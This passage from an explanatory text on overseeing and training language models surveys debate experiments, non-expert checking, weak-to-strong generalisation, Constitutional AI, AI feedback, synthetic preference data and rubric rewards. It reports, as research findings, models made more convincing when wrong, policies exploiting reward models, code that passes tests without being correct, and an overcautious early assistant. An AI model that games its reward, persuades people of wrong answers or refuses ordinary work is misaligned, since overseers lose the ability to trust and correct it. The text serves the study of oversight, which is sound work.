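| The story itself (from an earlier study) | 89% |

Judges who saw a debate did almost as well as people who had read the story, though Khan and colleagues expect careful readers to score above 89% on the selected questions. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript, and using transcripts would make debates easier to organise.

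The judges also had a good sense of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgements made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges got 94% of those right. Accuracy on the rest must have been about 77%, so a developer could spend extra time on them.

Debate may also make human approval safer to train on. Wen and colleagues found that training for approval made wrong answers more convincing. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy, but more persuasive debaters raised it, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the added persuasiveness. If this holds when models are trained to win debates, developers could reward them for winning without knowing the right answers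 themselves.

These results depend heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. The judges lacked only information, whereas a future annotator may have all the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning. The debaters had also already been through RLHF, which tends to make models honest, so models that try to deceive might be better at defending wrong answers.

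Results from later studies are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the judges were weak AI models and the consultant argued for whichever answer it chose, as a real assistant would. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but it helped when the consultant was wrong. In 2025, Engels and colleagues found that better judges improved results but better debaters made no difference. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any such method worked better with human judges than simply showing them a leading model's own answer.

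### Doing better than simply trusting the model

Annotators' accuracy should be compared with the model's own because an annotator can always accept the model's answer without checking it. If the model is right 75% of the time, an annotator who does this is also right 75% of the time, so oversight adds something only if it raises accuracy above 75%.

Bowman and colleagues seemed to have achieved this in 2022 with a *sandwiching* experiment. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the participants and that of the experts who supply the correct answers. Participants chatted with an unreliable model about difficult questions. They did better than both people without the model and the model alone, and they said cross-examining it had helped.

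Recchia and colleagues reanalysed about 400 of these conversations on factual questions, and about 400 more from a repeat of the experiment. Participants whose final answers were right had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answers were wrong. In the repeat, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This suggests that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model, which requires no skill at spotting its mistakes.

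A simple calculation shows why this advantage shrinks as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Using the person's answer where possible and the model's elsewhere gives:

20% + 80% × 75% = 80%

That is five points better than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 96%, a gain of one point. If the model already has all of the person's knowledge, the gain is zero.

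The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern also didn't appear in Bowman's other task, answering questions about long texts, so something else must explain the gain there.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. They made a first guess, chatted with the model and then answered again. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

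Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they had noticed contradictions in the model's responses or worked out the answer from them. But the overall accuracy implies that they also answered wrongly in about 100 cases where the model was right, more than the 72 they gained.

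People who saw both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and the planned tests found no significant benefit. But when the model was wrong, those who saw both arguments were more accurate. Although the researchers had not planned this analysis, its result matches what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges. Cases where the model is wrong matter most for oversight, but if the model is usually right, an overall average hides the benefit in those cases.

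A lack of time or effort might explain the poor result, since participants spent about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues therefore had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

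The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, so the list did not help. Experts judged only about 40% of its questions useful, and a better list might have worked. Ten other people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, though with so few people this could be chance.

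After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. A long answer with a wrong conclusion usually contains many true statements, and each one a person verifies can make the conclusion seem more credible. The later participants received a $15 bonus per correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect.

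The freelancers earned at least $17.50 per question, whereas a comparison of two Atari clips in 2017 cost less than one cent. Careful checking by non-experts was expensive and no more accurate than trusting the model. The study tested only simple forms of help, with models that are now old, so better methods may still succeed. As a free precaution, annotators can record their own judgement before they see the model's answer.

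### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Developers can divide the answers between people and a model instead of having a person and the model judge every answer together. An AI rater judges each answer and attaches a confidence level to its rating. The software accepts the high-confidence ratings and sends the remaining answers to people.

Suppose the AI rater is confident on 80% of answers and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If people are right 75% of the time on every kind of answer, the combination gives:

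80% × 95% + 20% × 75% = 91%

Having people judge only the fifth of answers that the automated rater is least sure about works better than using either people or the rater alone. This requires that the rater's confidence reflect how likely it is to be right, and that people do better than the rater on the cases it finds difficult. If people were right on only 55% of those cases, sending them to people would make the result worse.

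In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested combining human raters with an AI rater to check facts in AI-written answers, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. Giving people an AI assistant improved their accuracy further. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but were better at deciding when to trust it if they saw only search results and evidence. This fits Recchia's finding that people judge poorly once they know the model's answer.

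The combination does not catch errors that the AI rater makes confidently, because no person sees those answers. A developer would have to send people a random sample of the confident ratings as well.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

All of these methods try to improve the labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked in 2023 what happens if the labels stay imperfect but the model learning from them is more capable than whoever wrote them. A capable model may already have a good idea of what makes an answer correct. Mostly correct labels might be enough for it to learn which idea to use, and it could then be right even where the labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

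They could not test it with people and a superhuman model, so they used a small language model in place of the people. As Leike explains, they trained the small model on half of the data with correct labels and had it label the other half. A larger model then learned from those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which shows the best it could do. The *performance gap recovered* measures how close it came:

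performance gap recovered = (large model's score − small model's score) / (best possible score − small model's score)

If the small model scores 70%, the large model trained on its labels scores 80%, and the large model trained on correct labels scores 90%, then training on the small model's labels recovers 10 points of the 20-point gap, or 50%. A large model that copies the small one's mistakes recovers 0%.

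On a range of language tasks, the large model did better than the small model that had labelled its data, even when the large model's training had used about 10,000 times as much computing. But when trained as a reward model for chatbot answers, it improved very little on the small model. Leike considers this some evidence that ordinary RLHF will not scale, because strong models trained on weak human labels would fall well short of their abilities. He adds that this is an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models. Human errors could be easier for a large model to avoid learning, or harder if many annotators share them.

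*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied tasks that nobody can check objectively. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. A stronger Claude model played the expert, writing detailed feedback and giving a score out of 100. Training directly on about 100,000 of the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points and the research plans by 18. Ye and Benton treated these improvements as 100% of the performance gap and measured how much of it they could recover with methods that needed less expert feedback. Each of these methods used the model being trained, or a version of it, as the grader.

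| How the grader learned from the expert | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (the expert only showed when to stop training) | 8% | 39% |
| Grading instructions based on the expert's feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the expert's written feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

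The top row comes closest to weak-to-strong generalisation, because the grader is no better than the model it trains. It recovered little for stories and less than half for research plans. Overoptimisation began within a few hundred steps, so without the expert's checks, training would have continued past the best point. Adding a limited amount of good feedback helped much more than relying on generalisation alone. Graders trained only on the expert's scores, without the written comments, were much less reliable.

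However, the expert in this experiment was more capable than the model it supervised, and its scores were also used to measure how well each method worked. The results therefore apply to a developer with too few experts, not to one whose model has surpassed them. The savings might also not be enough with human experts, because a tenfold reduction still leaves around 10,000 judgements. If a researcher needed half an hour to assess each plan, that would take two and a half person-years.

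### Evidence when nobody knows the right answer

Leike points out that expert labels will eventually run out, and that some outcomes are too dangerous to test, such as whether an AI agent's actions would harm someone. He proposes planting a flaw in an output and asking which version is better. Nobody has to know how good the original was, because the damaged version is very probably worse.

To test critiques or debate in this way, a developer would show annotators pairs of original and damaged outputs, giving some of them an AI assistant's help and others none. The help works if annotators who receive it choose the original more often than those who don't, and more often than the assistant does alone. In some tests, the assistant should defend the damaged version, because that is when annotators need to overrule it. The advantage should persist as the tasks get harder and as other models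 learn to insert subtler flaws.

To test weak-to-strong generalisation, a developer can take tasks with reliable answers, hide the answers, and train a model on labels from people who find the tasks difficult. The share of the performance gap recovered should stay high as the model becomes more capable than the people. On tasks without reliable answers, the developer can edit an answer to include flaws that annotators usually miss and check whether the reward model scores the original higher. A reward model that has only learned to predict annotators' choices will miss the flaws too.

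Planted flaws are useful evidence only if they resemble the mistakes models make. CriticGPT learned to overlook many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so it scored better on those bugs than on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

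## Having an AI model make the comparisons

Developers can also have a language model make the final choice, which critique and debate leave to a person. Researchers call these choices *AI feedback*, and RLHF that uses them *RLAIF*. For each comparison, the model gets a prompt, two answers and a written principle for choosing between them. Developers then train a reward model on its choices, and the rest of training proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

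An AI judge costs at most a few cents per comparison and doesn't get tired. Experiments suggest it can replace most human comparisons on familiar tasks such as summarising, but its mistakes are harder to average out than those of a varied group of people.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's 2022 assistant gave overcautious replies, and correcting them with human feedback would have meant collecting new comparisons under new instructions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead had a language model judge which replies were harmful, using 16 written principles that they called a constitution.

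The researchers first had a model correct its own answers. A model trained only to be helpful answered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these prompts and a language model had written the rest. The researchers asked the model to criticise each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it, and repeated this four times. For example, the model first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then rewrote its answer to advise against it. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. The researchers then trained another language model to imitate the rewritten answers.

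The newly trained model then wrote two answers to each prompt for comparison. A separate model, the judge, received the conversation, one of the principles, and the answers labelled A and B. One principle was to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge's input ended with "The answer is:", and the software recorded the probability the judge assigned to A and to B as the next word.

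The reward model learned from these probabilities directly. If the judge gives A 70%, the loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than B. Using the probabilities worked much better than rounding them to a win or loss, which is all a person's click records. When the judge reasoned step by step first, however, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give more extreme replies. The researchers fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so the target gap was at most 0.41.

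People still judged helpfulness. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so people made 43% of its training comparisons. Crowdworkers also made about 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models.

They found the new assistant less harmful than the ones trained on human feedback, at the same level of helpfulness, and almost never evasive. But this wasn't a fair test of AI judges against human ones, because the older human comparisons were collected when the instructions encouraged evasion, whereas the researchers now told testers to prefer replies that explained an objection.

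The clearer advantage is that developers can easily change the goal. When too much training led the assistant to tell hostile users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions, which seemed to improve the replies.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, an explanation for general readers, also says the company uses the constitution at two points in training. It adds that reviewing even some of a model's outputs takes more time and money than many researchers have.

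### Human and AI choices on the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a more direct test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took the human comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected for summaries and Anthropic had collected for dialogue, and had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, judge the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI's, used each to train a smaller PaLM 2 model, and had people judge the results. The AI-feedback version used no human comparisons in training, although it reused prompts and answers from the human datasets.

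The order of the two summaries influenced the judge's choice. When the researchers swapped them, PaLM 2 L picked the same position again 18% of the time, nearly always the first. The smallest model did so 56% of the time. The researchers therefore had the judge compare every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

| What people were asked | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Is this summary better than the initial model's? | 71% | 73% |
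| Is this reply more helpful than the initial model's? | 63% | 64% |
| Is this reply harmless? | 88% | 76% |

The small differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the initial model, but adjusting for length reduced their scores about equally, to 59% and 61%.

The AI's choices matched the human ones 78% of the time on summaries, counting only pairs where the annotator was confident. The figure was about 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues also found that a reward model that agrees with people more often doesn't always produce a better policy. They wrote two sets of instructions for the AI judge and trained a reward model on the choices it made under each. The reward model that matched people less often (74% against 78%) produced the better policy, whose summaries people preferred 59% of the time. A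 developer therefore needs to test the trained policy as well as the judge.

In another version, the judge scored every answer during training, with no reward model in between. It gave a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the software took the weighted average, so 60% on 8 and 40% on 7 gave 7.6. No person could keep up this scoring over a full training run. Direct scoring also avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date as the policy changes. People preferred the resulting summaries to the initial model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when a reward model was first trained on the same small judge's choices.

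Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including a second judgement with the two samples in reverse order. A human comparison cost about $0.67, based on Google Cloud's charge for labelling roughly 300 words.

### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers first used AI judges to collect preferences, then to evaluate models, and more recently to grade answers against rubrics. But Srivastava and Aggarwal's *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025, updated June 2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant way to align models.

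In their 2026 experiment, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a Gemini-based model to make all the choices that annotators would otherwise have made. The Chinese company Skywork AI combined human and AI judges to build reward models in 2025, and Apple compared AI judges with professional annotators in 2026. These are research projects, so we can't tell from them what share of the comparisons behind a commercial chatbot comes from AI.

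### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and AI choices. But a developer with a fixed budget can buy far more AI choices, so Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI choices bought with the same amount of money. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families, to give helpful replies and to summarise posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO.

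They priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on an Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for between 39,000 and 45,000 samples, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each. This price is an estimate of what similar data would cost to collect, and it covers only the annotators' pay. The main pattern held at every price they tried between $1.00 and $1.60.

The cheaper alternative was entirely *synthetic*, meaning that AI models wrote the prompts and answers and also chose the better answer. An 8-billion-parameter model took on a random persona, wrote a conversation or a post, and produced two replies or summaries. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority choice became the label. Each comparison cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. Nearly all of this went to judging. For helpfulness, writing the data cost about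 $16, while the 32 rounds of votes cost $1,053.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers measured a *win rate*, the share of 2,048 test items on which another AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, and more data helped little or made results worse. Olmo's win rate for helpfulness fell from about 88% to 79% at the $1,000 level, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Unfinished replies are easy to count, so a sudden rise in them can serve as a warning that a model needs a full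 evaluation.

Human data improved the models slowly but kept helping for longer than synthetic data did. On helpfulness, the best human dataset, HelpSteer3, overtook the synthetic data only at $13,000, and only for Llama and Qwen. On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with a best of 72% with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate was 41% before training, and training on 230 human comparisons lowered it to 20%. It took about 6,000 comparisons, costing $7,800, to return to its starting level.

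The source of the human data also mattered a great deal. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes were worse than untrained ones, even after the researchers filtered the data. People vote for jokes and for comments they happen to see, so votes are a poor measure of helpfulness.

On average, no mixture of human and synthetic data beat the better of the two sources alone. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Even 1% of the budget bought about 12,700 synthetic helpfulness comparisons, more than the 9,900 human ones. On summaries, Llama scored 52% to 56% with mixed data, lower than with either source alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from adding AI choices to human ones.

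### How far to trust the budget result

The final judge was a language model with about 20 billion parameters. Two of the researchers also judged 50 of the pairs for each task. The model agreed with them on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness pairs, and on 78% and 66% of the summary pairs, which is about as often as the two agreed with each other. But the sample was so small that a bias large enough to explain Llama's 13-point gap on summaries could have gone unnoticed.

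The instructions for judging summaries are a particular concern because Banerjee and colleagues told the judge to mark down summaries that repeated passages or were longer than the original post before considering how well they covered the post. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data. The researchers argue that the shorter answers make length an unlikely explanation for the advantage of synthetic data, but that reasoning fits a judge that favours long answers, and this one was instructed to value brevity. Length cannot explain everything, though, because models trained on mixed data wrote the shortest summaries and still did worse than those trained on synthetic data.

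The human and synthetic datasets also contained different prompts and answers, so some of the synthetic data's advantage may come from imitating better answers rather than from better choices between them. Lee and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of the choices and uses human judges, so it is stronger evidence that AI judges can match people. Banerjee and colleagues' experiment is more useful for planning a small budget, at least for models of this size. Synthetic data written by a larger model might raise the level at which the improvement stops.

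### Choosing which comparisons people make

In both failed attempts to mix human and AI choices, the researchers trained on the two as if they were equally reliable. Other projects use the human choices to correct the AI's, or have people judge only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong.

*RLTHF* (2025) starts by having a language model label every pair and training a reward model on those labels. The reward model's scores help identify groups of pairs that the language model probably labelled wrongly. People relabel these pairs, and the process repeats. The developers report that the method matches the quality of fully human-labelled data while saving most of the human work.

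The most detailed test of a hybrid is by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and selected 26 million to train their reward models. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about 1 million pairs in eight rounds, or about 2.5% of the collection. Language models judged many of those pairs, so people checked an even smaller share.

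In each round, people carefully checked some pairs, and the researchers used these to find the reward model's mistakes. They then searched the unchecked pairs for similar cases. The number they retrieved for each checked pair depended on *p*, the probability the reward model gave to the correct answer. If *p* was 50% or less, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, so a correct prediction made with 75% confidence led to two more pairs. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

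The second stage needed no people. The software kept a pair if the reward model's preference matched the existing label. Otherwise, language models, given human-checked examples, judged the pair again. A second reward model, trained only on the human-checked pairs, helped filter the collection.

Liu and colleagues measured what people contributed in the first round by averaging a reward model's scores on tests of whether it picks the better answer. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models human-checked examples raised the average 0.9 points above what they achieved alone.

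The second figure does not mean that people are always better judges. In a separate test, the researchers varied what help the annotators had:

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needed | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, under strict rules | 3.2 points |

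People without help improved the results about as little as the AI judges did. Nearly all of the human benefit came from people who could look things up, have an AI assistant run code, and compare the results before deciding. They were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to an AI model. Slight differences in quality between the three groups of pairs could explain up to 0.6 points, but not the largest gain.

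Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, but 290,000 selected pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The researchers had not tried the strongest reasoning models as judges because of cost and access limits, so newer judges may need less human help than these figures suggest.

### Correcting the AI's choices

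A developer can also use human labels to estimate an AI judge's average bias and then subtract it. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 65% of 100,000 pairs. People label 1,000 of those pairs and pick the longer answer in 52%, while the judge picks it in 64% of the same 1,000. The judge picks the longer answer 12 points more often than people do, so a better estimate of how often people would pick it across the full set is 65 − 12 = 53%.

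*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for training on a small set of human choices and a much larger set of AI choices. The correction gave better results than simply mixing the two sets, which suggests that the earlier failures came partly from how the researchers combined the data.

*ABC-Align* (2026) applies a related idea to reward models, with human labels on only 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Its main experiments simulated the AI judge's mistakes by reversing 5% to 20% of the labels at random. When the researchers used a real AI judge, it disagreed with people mostly about the style of the answers.

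A reward model averages out a judge's random mistakes but learns its consistent ones. If a judge makes mistakes only when the better answer is written plainly, the reward model learns to score plain writing lower, and the policy learns to avoid it.

### Agreement between AI judges

AI judges learn from human writing and often from human comparisons, so they may repeat the errors people share, and they can also add their own. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) warns that an AI annotator's biases can pass to the reward model and then to the policy. Lee and colleagues say that reinforcement learning may amplify these biases. They recommend trained human experts as the standard in areas such as medicine and law, where mistakes can do serious harm.

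An AI judge is more consistent than people, but it can still be biased. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, the judge's individual votes matched its majority choice about 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summaries. A judge that always prefers confident answers would also be consistent, and repeating the question would not correct that bias. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 judgements with different reasoning, agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%.

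Using different models may not solve this either. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, asked two people and five AI models to judge whether later papers had answered 90 research questions. The strongest models agreed with one another well above chance (kappa 0.60), but much less with the professional annotator. The two people also agreed much less with each other (0.17). Agreement between models would therefore have been a greatly inflated estimate of their reliability. The low agreement between the two people also suggests, as Mao concludes, that the categories were unclear, so the models were not necessarily wrong.

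*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), by Almaghout, Federmann and Gao at Apple, compares four language models with professional annotators at marking errors in translated texts. It reports that the models sometimes agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, but that in most settings neither the models nor the people were reliable. The models had particular trouble with minor errors. On one test, two people's markings of minor errors overlapped with a score of 0.33 out of 1, while the models' overlap with people was only 0.12 to 0.17. The gap was much smaller for major errors. As translations improve, the remaining differences are mostly minor ones, which these models judge least well.

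### Auditing an AI judge

An AI judge is easier to examine than a changing team of annotators. A developer can run it again on the same pairs, reverse their order, lengthen one answer without improving it, or change a single principle, and see which choices change. But the developer still needs reliable human labels to find out whether those choices are right.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of labels needed for such an audit. Its method first has the judge and several other AI models score every item. It then draws 20 random samples, each as large as the developer can pay people to label. It measures how closely the judge agrees with the other models in each sample, and keeps the sample where that agreement is closest to the agreement in the full set. People label only that sample, and the developer calculates how well the judge agrees with their labels.

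The average error in this estimate was 18.7% lower than with a random sample, so the researchers needed about a third fewer human labels for the same accuracy. The other models only help choose the sample, and the judge's rating depends on people's labels, so the audit can still detect a bias that all the models share. In that case, though, the sample may be no better than a random one.

An audit of 400 human comparisons at $1.30 each costs $520, less than the $1,053 Banerjee and colleagues spent on judging their synthetic helpfulness data. But overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. If a judge is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of those where the worse answer sounds more confident, and the latter make up 5% of the sample, its overall accuracy is still 87.5%. The developer should therefore label extra pairs of the kinds most likely to mislead the judge, and repeat the audit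 on outputs from the latest policy.

### The work left for people

People still have to write the principles and decide whose values they should reflect. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles for research in a fairly improvised way, and recommended that a wider group develop such principles in future. A principle can replace thousands of comparisons, so a badly written one can affect just as many. Developers can test a draft by having several people apply it to the same pairs. If they disagree about what it requires, an AI judge may apply one interpretation without anyone noticing.

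People also have to settle cases where the AI judge changes its choice when the order of the answers is swapped, or where it disagrees with a careful annotator. Some of these cases need more evidence, such as a search or a test of the code. Others, like the psychiatrists' dispute over AI reminders, need a policy decision, and collecting more AI votes can't settle them.

When an AI model makes the comparisons, people make fewer judgements, but each one takes more skill and time. Unell and colleagues cite a cost of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. At that rate, if checking an answer about cancer treatment took half an hour, auditing the AI judge on 400 answers would cost $100,000, and using a third fewer labels would save about $33,000.

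## Paying experts to write tests and rubrics instead of comparing answers

In the half hour an oncologist might take to judge one answer from a model, they could instead write down what a correct answer must contain, and software could apply those criteria to any number of answers. AI companies now pay experts in many professions to write such criteria.

A computer can check the answers to some problems by itself, for instance by comparing a number or running a program. The score from such a check is called a *verifiable reward*. For work with no single right answer, such as a legal memo, experts write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an AI model uses to grade each attempt.

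### Five million answers without a human judge

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic problems without human judgement of its answers. The researchers skipped the usual first step of imitating human examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

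The reward had two equally weighted parts. The first part rewarded accuracy. For mathematics problems, the model had to write its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that software could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, software ran the model's program on prepared tests. The second part rewarded the model for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began.

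The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training algorithm compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. As in COACH, the signal depends on how well the policy usually does, but here it comes from a formula instead of a human trainer.

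Each training step used 32 questions, or 512 attempts, and training lasted 10,400 steps:

10,400 × 512 ≈ 5.3 million answers

The run went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions. A person who spent one minute on each of the 5.3 million answers would need about 44 working years.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps without having been shown how.

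The researchers decided against a reward model for these problems because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs. For the later, general-purpose DeepSeek-R1, they needed reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led the policy to exploit them. A mechanical check, by contrast, had remained useful for more than 10,000 steps.

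But that check covered only the final answer and its format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the team collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but people found the results easier to read.

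### When a problem stops being useful

If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they all earn the same accuracy reward, so the model learns nothing from them. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge for difficult questions, and notes that one training method removes questions that no attempt has solved. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed only about 1.6% of the time.

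The same thing happens when all 16 attempts succeed. A problem is useful only while the model solves it some of the time, so a stronger model needs harder problems. An expert's test can score any number of attempts, but it stops being useful for training once the model passes it every time.

### Computer-checked proofs

A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with a known answer, so someone normally has to read it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians rewrite proofs as code for Lean, a program that verifies them. This reduces the need for people to check the same proof repeatedly.

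On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an internal model reported progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover about 9% of them.

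OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. That is a small share, but it includes only errors found within a day.

A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones, so it would catch a sign error that breaks a fully coded argument. It does not check whether the coded statement matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. If the code defines a term slightly differently, a valid proof may settle a different question. A person therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

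### Tests that miss errors

Tests for ordinary software give weaker guarantees than a proof checker because they cover only some inputs. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' study had 34 tests on average. With randomly chosen inputs, 34 tests have a 71% chance (0.99³⁴) of missing a fault that affects 1% of inputs.

Training then makes the problem worse. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, and another 5% are wrong but pass every test. A third of the rewarded programs are wrong, and training makes both kinds more common. If a faulty approach is easier to learn than the correct one, its share of the rewarded programs may grow. In Wen and colleagues' study, programs became more convincing but not more correct.

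Tests can also reject correct work, as grading software did with some of the physics answers. If a test checks only the final answer, a model can get it right through faulty reasoning or, when there are few possible answers, by guessing.

Experts therefore need time to try to break their own tests. They can write several wrong solutions with plausible faults to check that the tests reject them, and correct solutions in unusual forms to check that the tests accept them. This makes each problem more expensive, but a mistake in a test affects every attempt it scores.

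### How a rubric becomes a reward

Most professional work can't be checked by running it, as a program can. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars to have professionals define what good work looks like in their fields.

An expert typically starts with a realistic request and lists what a good response must contain. If someone asks for a walking tour for elderly people, the criteria might be whether the plan includes rest breaks, whether the routes are accessible, whether the walking time is realistic, and whether the sights suit the visitors' interests. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question. During training, an AI model reads each attempt, answers the questions, and software combines the answers into a score. A simple formula is:

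reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If accessibility has a weight of 3 and the other three criteria have a weight of 1 each, a plan that fails only on accessibility earns 3/6, or 0.5. With equal weights it would earn 0.75. The algorithm can then compare a group of attempts by their rewards, as it does with tests.

Dzieza found more elaborate divisions of labour, in which some workers wrote rubrics and others graded those rubrics. Others wrote an ideal answer for each rubric, or explained every step of their reasoning for a model to learn from. For some projects, teams of professionals produced a hundred or more emails, spreadsheets and presentations for an invented business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. Another team then used these files to write tasks that the client's model could not yet do.

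### One attempt at training with rubrics

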